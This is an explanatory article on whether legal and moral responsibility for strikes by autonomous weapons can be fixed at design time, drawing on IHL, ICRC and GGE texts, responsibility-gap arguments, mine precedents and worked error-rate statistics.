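# Can responsibility for autonomous weapon outcomes be fixed at design time?

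## What does it mean to fix responsibility before a weapon is used?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies, and so does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles on its own, which the United States Navy brought into service in 1980. Newer weapons search wide areas of land for hours at a time, often with software trained on examples.

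With a rifle or an ordinary missile, the person who picked the target is the natural one to question if it turns out to be a civilian. Nobody picks the individual target of an autonomous weapon, but people make many of the relevant decisions earlier. Engineers decide what the software will classify as a radar or a tank, and officers decide where the weapon may fly and for how long. These settings are the weapon's parameters. Design time covers everything people decide before someone activates the weapon for a particular operation, including parameters that staff officers set long before. Use time runs from the decision to activate the weapon until its last strike. Fixing responsibility at design time means holding that people can be answerable for a strike because of what they did during design time.

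### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed conflicts are fought. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines autonomous weapons as those that "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To engage a target is to apply force to it. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and software or a simple trigger compares the readings with a stored pattern, the target profile. If they match, the weapon strikes.

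The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI, so it includes mines. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to human staff. For responsibility, the most important consequence of how autonomous weapons work is that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

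Governments have spent years working on their own definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particular kinds of weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, defined such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still met the definition if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without that clause, a government could have argued that its weapon was not autonomous because staff had told it what to look for, which is true of every such weapon.

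The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, analysed the new wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The definition now depends on what a system "is capable of", adds that the engagement results in loss of life, and requires only that the weapon and its components be "operating together". The point about human-set parameters was kept as a common understanding, which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded a few hours before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing day. Under that understanding, a system is still an autonomous weapon if people set a category of targets and the system determines which members of it to strike. A "specific group of targets"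 is different because the personnel have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation.

"Any radar vehicle of this type inside this area" is a category, and a weapon sent out on that instruction is autonomous. "The radar vehicles that our drone crew watched parking behind the ridge this morning" is a specific group. People shape the strike in both cases, but they choose the actual vehicles only in the second.

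One rejected amendment shows how closely the definition of an autonomous weapon is tied to blame. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session, South Africa proposed on 31 August that the definition should cover systems that can "positively identify" a target, and its delegate argued that adding "positively" would help with accountability. The adopted text omits the word. That seems the better result, since the word would have made the definition depend on how well a system performed. A manufacturer whose weapon confused lorries with radars might then have argued that it had not built an autonomous weapon.

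Sari sees a different problem with the adopted wording. In a modern network, one sensor may spot an object, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a third machine may strike it, and the combination can change from hour to hour. If the ability to contribute is enough, a sensor that is not itself a weapon may count as part of one, and states may have to examine it as one. More people's early decisions would then matter for responsibility, and those people would be harder to identify beforehand.

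The definition is not yet binding. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature, and in November 2026 the treaty's member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### Who decides what, and when

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a series of steps, though lawyers often talk about it as one act. Military staffs begin with a pool of candidates and narrow it by applying military and legal criteria. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part, matching an object against a profile that people have already written. On this account, selection is never fully automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and the useful question is how people and machine divide the work.

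In an invented example, an army wants to destroy the mobile radar vehicles that guide its enemy's air-defence missiles. Staff officers and procurement officials write a requirement for a loitering munition (such as the Israeli Harpy or Harop), an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. They also require it to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. This second requirement looks purely technical, but it already rules out asking a person before each strike. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a similar point about procurement generally in a note for a briefing, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists among the expert group's events. The note described procurement as the phase when officials specify how humans and machines will interact.

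Engineers at the company that wins the contract then collect recordings of radar vehicles and other traffic, and train the recognition software on them. If the recordings include few civilian lorries of a certain shape, the software has little basis for distinguishing those lorries from radar vehicles. Two years before the strike, the engineers also fix the match threshold, the score above which the software treats an object as a radar vehicle. Raising the threshold lets more radars escape, while lowering it puts more lorries at risk, so any choice of threshold also decides, whether or not the person choosing it knows this, how the errors are divided between the army and the people on the road.

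Next, company and government testers choose the terrain, weather and civilian vehicles for the tests, the number of runs, and what result is good enough. The expert group's draft report of July 2026 called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement.

In the legal review, government lawyers examine whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, requires this review. The lawyers can approve the munition, reject it or attach conditions, such as keeping it away from civilian traffic, but they mostly work from the evidence that the testers give them. The treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, such as Turkey, which said for the record at the September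 meeting that states should conduct such reviews according to their own obligations.

Months before the strike, officers at headquarters set the region's defaults for the area the munition may search and the time it may stay in the air, in this case six hours. The GGE's December draft listed duration and geographical scope, along with target types and the number of engagements, among the limits that keep a weapon's effects under control. An officer who halves the default search area may spare more civilians than an engineer who spends a year working on the software.

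A commander in the field then receives a report that radars are moving in a certain valley, leaves the default settings unchanged and activates the weapon. Once activated, it can select and strike targets without further human action. The ICRC holds that the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its six hours, would be lawful. Sari doubts that anyone can complete that judgement so early.

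Three hours later a civilian lorry with a folded crane behind its cab drives through the valley. The software scores it above the threshold, and the munition dives and kills the driver.

The example is easy in one respect, because a military radar is a military objective by nature, the least controversial sort of target in the ICRC's view, so nobody chose an unlawful category of target. The trouble lies in how well the target profile matched the object and in who knew what. The people who understood the software never saw the valley, and the commander, who roughly knew the valley, had no way to inspect the threshold. So blaming either the programmer or the commander is not a satisfying first answer, and it matters a great deal what each of them had learned from the others.

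### Four kinds of responsibility

The driver's family, a prosecutor and a foreign government might all ask who is responsible for the death, and they would be asking different things.

Moral blame is the judgement that a person acted wrongly and deserves reproach. It depends on what she knew or ought to have known and on what else she could have done. People can reasonably blame an engineer who broke no law. Criminal guilt is narrower. A court must find that the accused did what the definition of a crime describes, with the state of mind it requires, such as intent or knowledge. Much blameworthy carelessness falls short of that. Human Rights Watch argues that victims' right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute serious violations of IHL, but a prosecutor can act on that duty only where someone's conduct and state of mind amount to a crime.

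Liability to pay means that the family may seek compensation from the manufacturer or the government. In some fields the law grants it without proof of fault, on the reasoning that whoever creates an unusual danger should pay for the harm it causes. State responsibility belongs to the country itself under international law. If its armed forces break an international rule, the state must answer for the breach and make reparation, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. The four kinds of responsibility can exist separately, so a government may owe compensation for the lorry even if no engineer or officer involved is guilty.

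Much of the dispute about design time depends on a further distinction, between duty and blame. A duty can exist before anything has gone wrong. The chief engineer must report any confusion between radars and civilian vehicles, and the headquarters staff must keep the default area off main roads. An army can write down such duties with a name and a date beside each. Blame comes afterwards, and depends on whether the engineer knew of the confusion, whether she stayed silent, and whether her silence contributed to the death. The list of duties helps to answer those questions because it shows what each person was supposed to do, but it cannot answer them alone. An engineer may do everything on her list and the driver may still die, or she may neglect it all and cause no death because no lorry ever enters the valley.

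The ICRC's position paper says that humans remain accountable for deciding whether an attack is lawful, but it expressly leaves aside the difficulty of holding them to account when something goes wrong. Armies can assign duties before a weapon is used, if they make the effort. The stronger claim, which is disputed, is that a person's conduct at design time can be enough to justify blaming or punishing her for a strike she never ordered and could not have imagined.

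### The responsibility gap and the three cases

The best-known reason for doubting the stronger claim is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that people ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one or the other controls it and can predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning in operation, both control and prediction weaken until blaming the maker or the operator becomes unjust. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in "Killer Robots". He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found that none of them could properly be blamed, and concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

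How much of this applies to the lorry depends on what people knew, which is still unspecified. There are three ways to complete the story, each with the same weapon, settings, valley and death.

In the known-defect case, tests two years earlier had shown that the software confused lorries carrying folded cranes with radar vehicles. The testers wrote this down and the chief engineer read it. Nobody changed the threshold, added recordings of such lorries or warned the armed forces, so the commander activated the weapon without knowing about the problem. It is hard to see a responsibility gap here, because at least one person knew of the danger that killed the driver and had two years to act on it.

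In the case of the known error rate, testing had found no particular weakness, only that a small share of the weapon's matches would be wrong and that some of those would be civilian vehicles. The company documented the rate, the legal reviewers and headquarters accepted it, and the commander had the figure in the manual. Everyone knew that a strike like this would probably happen eventually, though not that it would hit this lorry. People accept comparable risks with artillery, which also misses. But here each person can point to someone else who accepted the same figure, so it may be that nobody feels responsible for the approval.

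In the case of unforeseen behaviour, careful testers drove lorries with folded cranes past the sensors in many conditions, and the software rejected them every time. Investigators later trace the strike to a combination of low sun, a wet road and a loose tarpaulin that no reasonable tester would have thought to try. Matthias and Sparrow's argument is strongest here. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, sets out both sides of the dispute. A human being decided to use the weapon, and is a better candidate for guilt than a tool. Yet when the machine does something that nobody predicted or wanted, it can seem unfair to hold whoever made that decision responsible for the result.

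## When does an attack by an autonomous weapon begin, and who owes the legal duties?

Most of the rules that should have protected the lorry driver govern attacks. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including one committed in defence. That definition is easy to apply to a soldier who fires a rifle, but harder to apply to a munition that a commander activates at noon and that kills someone at three, using a threshold an engineer chose two years earlier. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins and which of the people involved the rules bind, and the two disputes affect each other.

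### What the rules on attacks require

Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A radar vehicle normally qualifies by its nature, but a civilian lorry needs some other basis, such as the enemy using it to move troops. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as firing a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

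Proportionality concerns the people and things near a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. If the munition had found a real radar parked beside a farmhouse, this rule would have covered the danger to the family inside. It fits the driver badly, because the software mistook his lorry for the target itself. His death is mainly a matter of distinction and of how well anyone checked the target.

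Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. The treaty's negotiators had rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. A strike on a civilian lorry therefore does not by itself prove a breach of Article 57. An investigator has to identify the people responsible and then ask what they did before the strike.

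### Who plans or decides upon an attack?

The duties to verify targets, to choose weapons carefully and to refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the negotiations in the 1970s, Austria and Switzerland argued that this could realistically mean only the higher levels of command. Switzerland then made a reservation, a statement limiting what a state accepts in a treaty, that Article 57(2) was "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons", because the wording might otherwise burden junior officers with their seniors' responsibilities.

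Gaudreau (2003) warned in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* that Switzerland's reservation considerably narrowed the range of people bound by the article. In its commentary on the treaty, the ICRC disagreed with the Swiss view and said that most delegations had wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat in which a low-ranking officer decides the fate of civilians. No state party formally objected to the reservation, but Switzerland withdrew it in 2005. If every army had adopted the Swiss rule, a captain who activated the munition in the valley would have had no duties under Article 57(2), and senior commanders would have had all of them.

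Under the British approach, who owes the legal duties depends on what a person does. The United Kingdom's statements on ratification (reproduced in WIPO's treaty database) refer to commanders "and others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks". The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The manual's test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. That seems the better test for autonomous weapons, because a staff officer without a command may decide more about a strike than the person who launches the weapon.

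The headquarters officers who set the default search area and the six-hour limit seem to pass this test. They knew the region and the enemy, and their choices shaped every strike there. The staff who approved the target profile are a harder case. They decided what the munition would treat as a radar vehicle, but perhaps before anyone had a particular operation in mind, and the treaty refers to people who plan "an attack". Approving a weapon's general behaviour is arguably closer to buying equipment than to planning.

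One objection to that reply is that these staff did part of the checking that Article 57 requires. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. With an autonomous weapon, people decide the legal category and set the required certainty before launch. National standards of certainty differ. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom presumes that a person is a civilian only where substantial doubt remains. Whoever approves the match threshold turns one of these standards into a number. If that person did not count as a planner, an army could take a legal judgement outside the scope of Article 57 by making it early.

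Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of IHL, supports including such staff. In a passage that Sari cites, he argues that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, provided that they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. This probably covers officers who approve a profile for a known enemy and region. Applying it to someone who approves a profile for general stock, years before any conflict, stretches the text. In both cases, the commander who later relies on the profile still owes the duty.

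Governments have not settled whether one person must hold all the legal duties. A 2021 report on autonomous weapons and IHL by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described two readings. Either the single commander who authorises the activation is responsible for the legal judgements, even if other people supply instructions and information, or everyone in the command chain who contributes to targeting shares that responsibility. SIPRI cited Spain for the first reading, Israel and Venezuela for the second, and Germany for both, so the two may be less opposed than they look. Critics of the shared reading fear that it will leave nobody fully responsible. Its defenders answer that armies already work this way, and that sharing does no harm as long as the chain is clear about who decides what and keeps a record. The record matters in the case of the known error rate,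 for example, because several people accepted the same figure.

Engineers usually fall outside Article 57 on either reading. SIPRI acknowledged that engineers' choices help to determine a weapon's effects, but the shared model covers only members of the command chain. An engineer who trains recognition software is designing a weapon, perhaps before there is a war, let alone an attack. The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities. At the design stage, the law relies mainly on the state's own legal review.

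The exception is an engineer who works with the unit. Suppose a company technician lowers the threshold the evening before the operation because the munition has been missing radars. She has discretion over how the next day's attack will go, and her civilian contract should not change that. The chief engineer in the known-defect case, by contrast, probably broke no duty under Article 57 by staying silent about the confusion between crane lorries and radars, although other law may apply to her.

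### The ICRC's answer: the attack begins at activation

The ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, if a commander activates a launcher with several missiles and it destroys three radars in an afternoon, the commander has carried out three attacks that all began at the same moment.

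The ICRC gives two reasons. The first is that people must make the legal assessments, and activation is their last chance to do so because the weapon then selects and strikes targets without them. The second is that states have already treated the laying of a mine as the moment when similar rules apply.

This is why the user must judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for all relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. In the valley, these might include a road reopening or families leaving a village. In an ICRC example similar to the lorry, someone who activates a weapon against enemy vehicles of a certain type carries out an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to set it off. So does someone who activates it without knowing what else might set it off.

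The ICRC's standard is demanding for the commander in the known-defect case, who had heard nothing about crane lorries. Ignorance alone would not be a defence, because the ICRC expects the user to understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error. But a commander who asked and received a false assurance has a much better defence than one who never asked. Where the error rate was known, the figure in the manual was a warning, and the ICRC's standard would probably forbid activation over a valley with civilian traffic. Where the behaviour was unforeseen, the words "reasonably foreseeable" protect the commander, if the testing was as careful as it seemed.

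The ICRC's account leaves unclear whether an attack begins when a weapon is activated or only when it engages something. If it begins only at engagement, a munition that finds no target in six hours and shuts itself down has made no attack, however recklessly the commander launched it. Yet in its example of civilian vehicles, the ICRC treats activation as the unlawful act. That position protects people better, because the legality of a launch does not then depend on who happens to drive past.

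In the ICRC's view, advance instructions alone do not satisfy the duty of precaution. Commanders must keep their information current up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, because the duty to cancel or suspend continues. A feature that shuts the weapon down does not discharge the duty on its own either. The treaty does not name the people who must cancel an attack, and the United Kingdom understands the duty to extend only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". If the munition has no working link, nobody can cancel or suspend the attack after activation, so on the British reading nobody is in breach when it dives on the lorry. The officials who, years earlier, required the munition to keep working under jamming would have removed a legal duty by removing the means of performing it.

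The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon, and that the rules may require using the other weapon. It also wants designers to let users monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons, or else to build in self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up that switches the weapon off. Article 57 thus covers the commander's choice of weapon, even if the weapon cannot be recalled later. But the argument has force only if the army owns a suitable alternative, and a commander whose army bought only unrecallable munitions has little choice.

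The ICRC's paper sets out what users must do, but a user who fails to do so has not necessarily committed a crime. The paper leaves accountability out of its scope and refers readers to a 2022 SIPRI study by Marta Bo and colleagues.

### Rival starting points

Diego Mauri, an Italian lawyer, argues from the treaty's definition of an attack that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. On this view the attack on the lorry lasted a few seconds. The definition supports this view by referring to acts of violence, since nothing violent happens while a munition circles. Jonathan Kwik, another scholar of autonomous weapons, objects that the narrowest reading, on which each firing is an attack, practically rules such weapons out, presumably because a person would have to assess each firing and no one is there to do it.

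Sari makes the most detailed case that the legal duties cannot all be completed at activation. Article 57 requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular things. A commander who has established that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives still cannot tell whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. At activation no object is in front of the sensor yet, so nobody can complete the verification duty then. The proportionality rule raises the same difficulty, because a commander cannot weigh the harm around a target without knowing where the target is.

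Sari then argues that the ICRC must either accept that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful or give up the claim that a machine may never perform any part of the assessment. If humans must make every legal determination before activation, no such weapon can meet the requirement, because the last determination always comes later. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. Sari rejects the claim instead, arguing that nothing in Article 57 reserves verification to humans, although humans owe the duty and must, other things being equal, do the work themselves where that is feasible and more reliable.

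His conclusion depends on how good the machine is. He contrasts the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, with a weapon that recognises objects by features it has learned from examples. The emission itself marks the hostile radar, so matching it applies the operators' legal category almost directly, whereas learned features only stand in for that category. The munition in the valley is like the second weapon, and its mistake is the kind that worries the ICRC.

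Much of the disagreement between governments concerns this delegation. SIPRI found that Australia, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that treat the limits on autonomy as a technical question that depends on what a system can do in given circumstances. Switzerland and Venezuela were among those that doubted whether software can make the judgements at all. Those who share this doubt conclude that the user must assess proportionality before the attack.

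One could also treat the whole operation, from activation to the last strike, as one attack. In remarks to the expert group in Geneva, the campaign group Article 36 (2015) accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but insisted that an attack must have limits in time and space. It warned that autonomy could broaden the concept of an attack until the user had little control. Governments have come closest to the broad view in their statements about proportionality. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage to consider is the one they anticipate from the attack as a whole, but this does not commit them to treating six hours of circling as one attack.

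If an army sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger assault on the enemy's air defences, the ICRC allows the commander to judge each strike in light of the whole assault, provided that the assault is a finite event and the strikes belong together. Without those limits, a commander could weigh a whole season's expected deaths against its expected gains, and any known error rate might look acceptable.

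Whether the attack on the lorry began at activation or at the strike matters less than the dispute suggests. On either account, people had to ensure before launch that the munition's strikes would be lawful, because they had no link to it afterwards. The difference is greater if an operator is watching. Under Sari's account the verification duty plainly continues until the strike, so an operator who sees the crane on a video feed and could stop the dive must do so. The ICRC reaches the same result through the duty to cancel. Neither account brings the company's engineers under Article 57, because the threshold was chosen two years before activation, the earlier of the two possible starting points.

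### Which moment counts when the settings are old?

Commanders decide with incomplete information, so it would be unfair to judge them by facts that emerged later. Under the Rendulic rule, a court must judge a military decision on the information available to the person at the time. The classic authority is the Hostages case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals in 1947 and 1948. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had retreated into northern Norway in 1944 and, expecting Soviet troops to pursue him, ordered the removal of the population and widespread destruction. The pursuit did not come. The tribunal accepted that one could well find the destruction unnecessary in hindsight, but it acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could honestly have led him to think it was necessary. It convicted him of other crimes.

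The case concerned the destruction of property in a retreat, but states have applied the idea to attacks too. Gaudreau counted thirteen states that had made statements about how commanders decide, all along these lines. Their wording differs, and the difference matters for the known defect. In the texts that WIPO reproduces, Austria relies on the information "actually available at the time of the decision". The United Kingdom refers to information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", and Belgium includes what it was feasible for the commander to obtain. The test report on crane lorries was in the company's files and not actually available to the commander, but an inquiry could fairly ask whether the army should have requested it.

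The rule does not specify which moment counts when one strike follows from several decisions made years apart. The most natural solution is to judge each person as of the time they made their own decision. Suppose that headquarters set the default search area in March, while the valley road was closed, and that the road reopened in May. An inquiry should judge the staff's original choice by what they could know in March. The commander who activates the munition in June adopts the old setting as part of a new decision, and should be judged by the information reasonably available in June.

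The staff may still be responsible, however, because leaving a setting in place can itself be a failure. British doctrine requires staff to review target lists constantly as circumstances change, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, placing something on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it, as Sari reports. Those rules concern targets people have already picked, but the reason behind them applies at least as strongly to a default search area, which affects objects nobody has looked at. If the staff learned in May that the road was open and did nothing, May is a relevant time for them too.

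The Rendulic rule also cannot excuse a commander who deliberately avoids learning the facts. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor concluded that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A court can ask whether an army that buys an autonomous weapon had any system for passing test results to the people who use it. But a court applying the rule judges each person only on their own knowledge. In the known-defect case, the engineer who knew of the danger did not plan the attack, and the commander planned it without knowing. Combining their knowledge would make the killing look avoidable, but neither of them would be a commander who knowingly accepted the risk.

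### What states decided about mines

States have faced this separation between a person's act and a weapon's effect for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII, on naval mines that explode on contact, forbade navies to lay unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them, or anchored mines unless they became harmless as soon as they broke loose. These rules concern how a mine is built, which a crew at sea can do little to change. But the convention applied them to the laying of mines, so a navy that bought unsuitable ones broke the rule when it laid them.

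Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the convention under which the expert group on autonomous weapons meets, regulates mines on land. It defines indiscriminate use as a kind of placement, so someone can break the rule by laying a mine that nobody ever steps on. The duty to give civilians effective warning, where circumstances permit, also applies to laying mines. The ICRC relies on this precedent, which supports treating the reckless activation of an autonomous weapon as unlawful even if the weapon never strikes anything.

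Sari objects to treating loitering munitions like mines, because a mine waits for something to set it off, whereas a loitering munition searches for targets. The difference is real, but it does not obviously favour a later duty. The commander in the valley does not know where the munition will strike, while a person who lays a mine at least knows where it is, so precautions before activation matter more for the munition.

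The protocol also sets failure limits comparable to the known error rate. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, its technical annex allows at most a tenth to fail to self-destruct within thirty days, and at most one in a thousand to still work as mines after 120 days. Negotiators set these limits in a treaty, where governments could debate them openly, instead of leaving each manufacturer to choose its own. Most states later decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC draws on that history in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict.

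Finally, the protocol makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines it uses, and obliges it to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them. Nobody first has to prove which soldier laid a mine or what that soldier foresaw. The clause does not make anyone criminally liable, and the duty it expressly imposes is to deal with the mines, which does little for the family of someone already killed. A similar clause for the munition would make the army's side responsible for it from activation until it had struck or shut down, even if no officer or engineer had been careless.

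## What can engineers and commanders foresee before the weapon is used?

The ICRC expects a commander to judge in advance every strike an autonomous weapon might make, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. How far this protects the lorry driver depends on what people can foresee from a test range or a headquarters, hours or years before the strike. A harm is foreseeable to someone if a reasonable person in their position, with the information they had or should have obtained, would recognise it as a real possibility. The harm need not be likely, and the person need not have thought of it.

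### A kind of harm, a rate of harm and a particular strike

Foreseeability is most familiar from negligence law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, explained the American version for readers interested in autonomous weapons. Injured people must show that they would have been unhurt if the defendant had acted differently, and also that the defendant's act was the "legal cause" of the injury. Courts came to hold that an act was not the legal cause if the defendant could not have foreseen the injury. Many American states now ask the more general question of whether the defendant created or increased the risk. An engineer who lowers a match threshold has plainly increased a risk, even if she could not have foreseen the lorry.

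Engineers and commanders can foresee a kind of harm, such as the software mistaking a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle, and its rate, such as one mistake for every thousand lorries. With some weapons, the user picks out the building or vehicle to be struck and so can also foresee the particular strike. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot, because the user does not choose the target. An engineer may therefore truthfully say that she could not have foreseen a particular driver's death, even though she foresaw that some lorry drivers would die.

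A court also has to decide how narrowly to describe the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workers could not have foreseen an explosion, but they could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for compensation.

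On that approach, the chief engineer in the known-defect case foresaw the relevant harm because she had read that the software confused crane lorries with radars. It would not matter that she had never heard of the valley. The case of unforeseen behaviour is harder because no reasonable tester would have thought of the loose tarpaulin, yet anyone who works with recognition software knows that it will sometimes fail in conditions nobody tried. That broad description fits every weapon of this type and does not help a tester decide what to change.

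### What an error rate predicts

Invented numbers can illustrate how a rate of harm relates to a single mission. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 passing civilian vehicles, and a munition strikes it. During a six-hour mission, 300 civilian vehicles pass. The army keeps several munitions over the valley, so the search continues after a strike.

The average number of wrongful strikes per mission is 300 × 1/1,000, or 0.3. Each vehicle has a 0.999 chance of passing safely, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance that the mission kills at least one driver by mistake.

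| Use of the weapon | Civilian vehicles passing | Average wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| One six-hour mission | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Ten missions | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 missions | 30,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |

Over 100 missions, the chance of no wrongful strike is less than one in a trillion, and the total will most likely fall between 20 and 40. The commander of any single mission can still correctly say that a wrongful strike was unlikely, but the company and headquarters cannot say this about the fleet. These deaths are, statistically, highly foreseeable, though whether near-certainty across a fleet amounts to knowledge in the criminal sense is a question for the law of war crimes.

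The commander can control much of the risk without changing the software. If the traffic is steady, cutting the mission from six hours to one reduces the chance of a wrongful strike from 26% to 5%. Engineers would have to make the software about six times as accurate to achieve the same reduction. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Almost no lorries then pass, so even mediocre software does little harm to civilians.

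The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so an error about one lorry does not change the chance of an error about the next. Real errors tend to cluster. If the software fails mainly in fog, most missions will be safer than average and a few will be much more dangerous. A commander who knows only the average cannot tell whether a particular mission is one of the dangerous ones.

### How many tests would establish the rate?

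The error rate in the commander's manual has to be estimated from tests. Suppose testers want to show that it is below one in 1,000 by driving civilian vehicles past the sensors. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, they would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors in 100 vehicles, so that result would prove little. The chance of seeing no errors falls to 5% only after 2,995 vehicles, which statisticians round to 3,000. The general result is called the rule of three. After n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

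The 95% means that a weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 trials without an error at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular weapon has a 95% chance of being good enough. After 300 trials without an error, the testers could rule out only rates above about one in 100 with the same confidence. At one in 100, a mission over the valley would cause three wrongful strikes on average and would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

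Even a weapon that is good enough can easily fail this test. Software with a true error rate of one in 3,000, three times better than necessary, would have only a 37% chance of completing the 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to reach the same conclusion. They may be tempted to adjust the software and start again until a run has no errors, but then the 95% confidence no longer holds, because with enough attempts a bad weapon will pass by luck.

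This works only if the test vehicles resemble the traffic where the army will use the weapon. Suppose that the software mistakes every lorry with a folded crane for a radar, and that one civilian vehicle in 5,000 nationwide is such a lorry. If the testers choose vehicles to match national traffic, 3,000 trials will more likely than not include no crane lorry. The weapon then passes, and correctly, because its error rate on national traffic is one in 5,000. But if a building site in the valley makes one vehicle in 50 a crane lorry, the weapon will encounter six of them on an average mission, and the munitions could strike all six.

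The testers could not have known about the building site, but they could have reported which vehicles they tried and how many of each, so that someone who knew the valley could notice which were missing. This record may matter more for responsibility than the rate itself, because a commander can use it to foresee a kind of harm that the average hides.

### When the battlefield differs from the tests

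Recognition software usually does worse on new material than on the material used to develop and test it. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Software has improved a great deal since then, but this drop occurred even though the team tried to keep conditions the same, and an enemy at war tries to change them.

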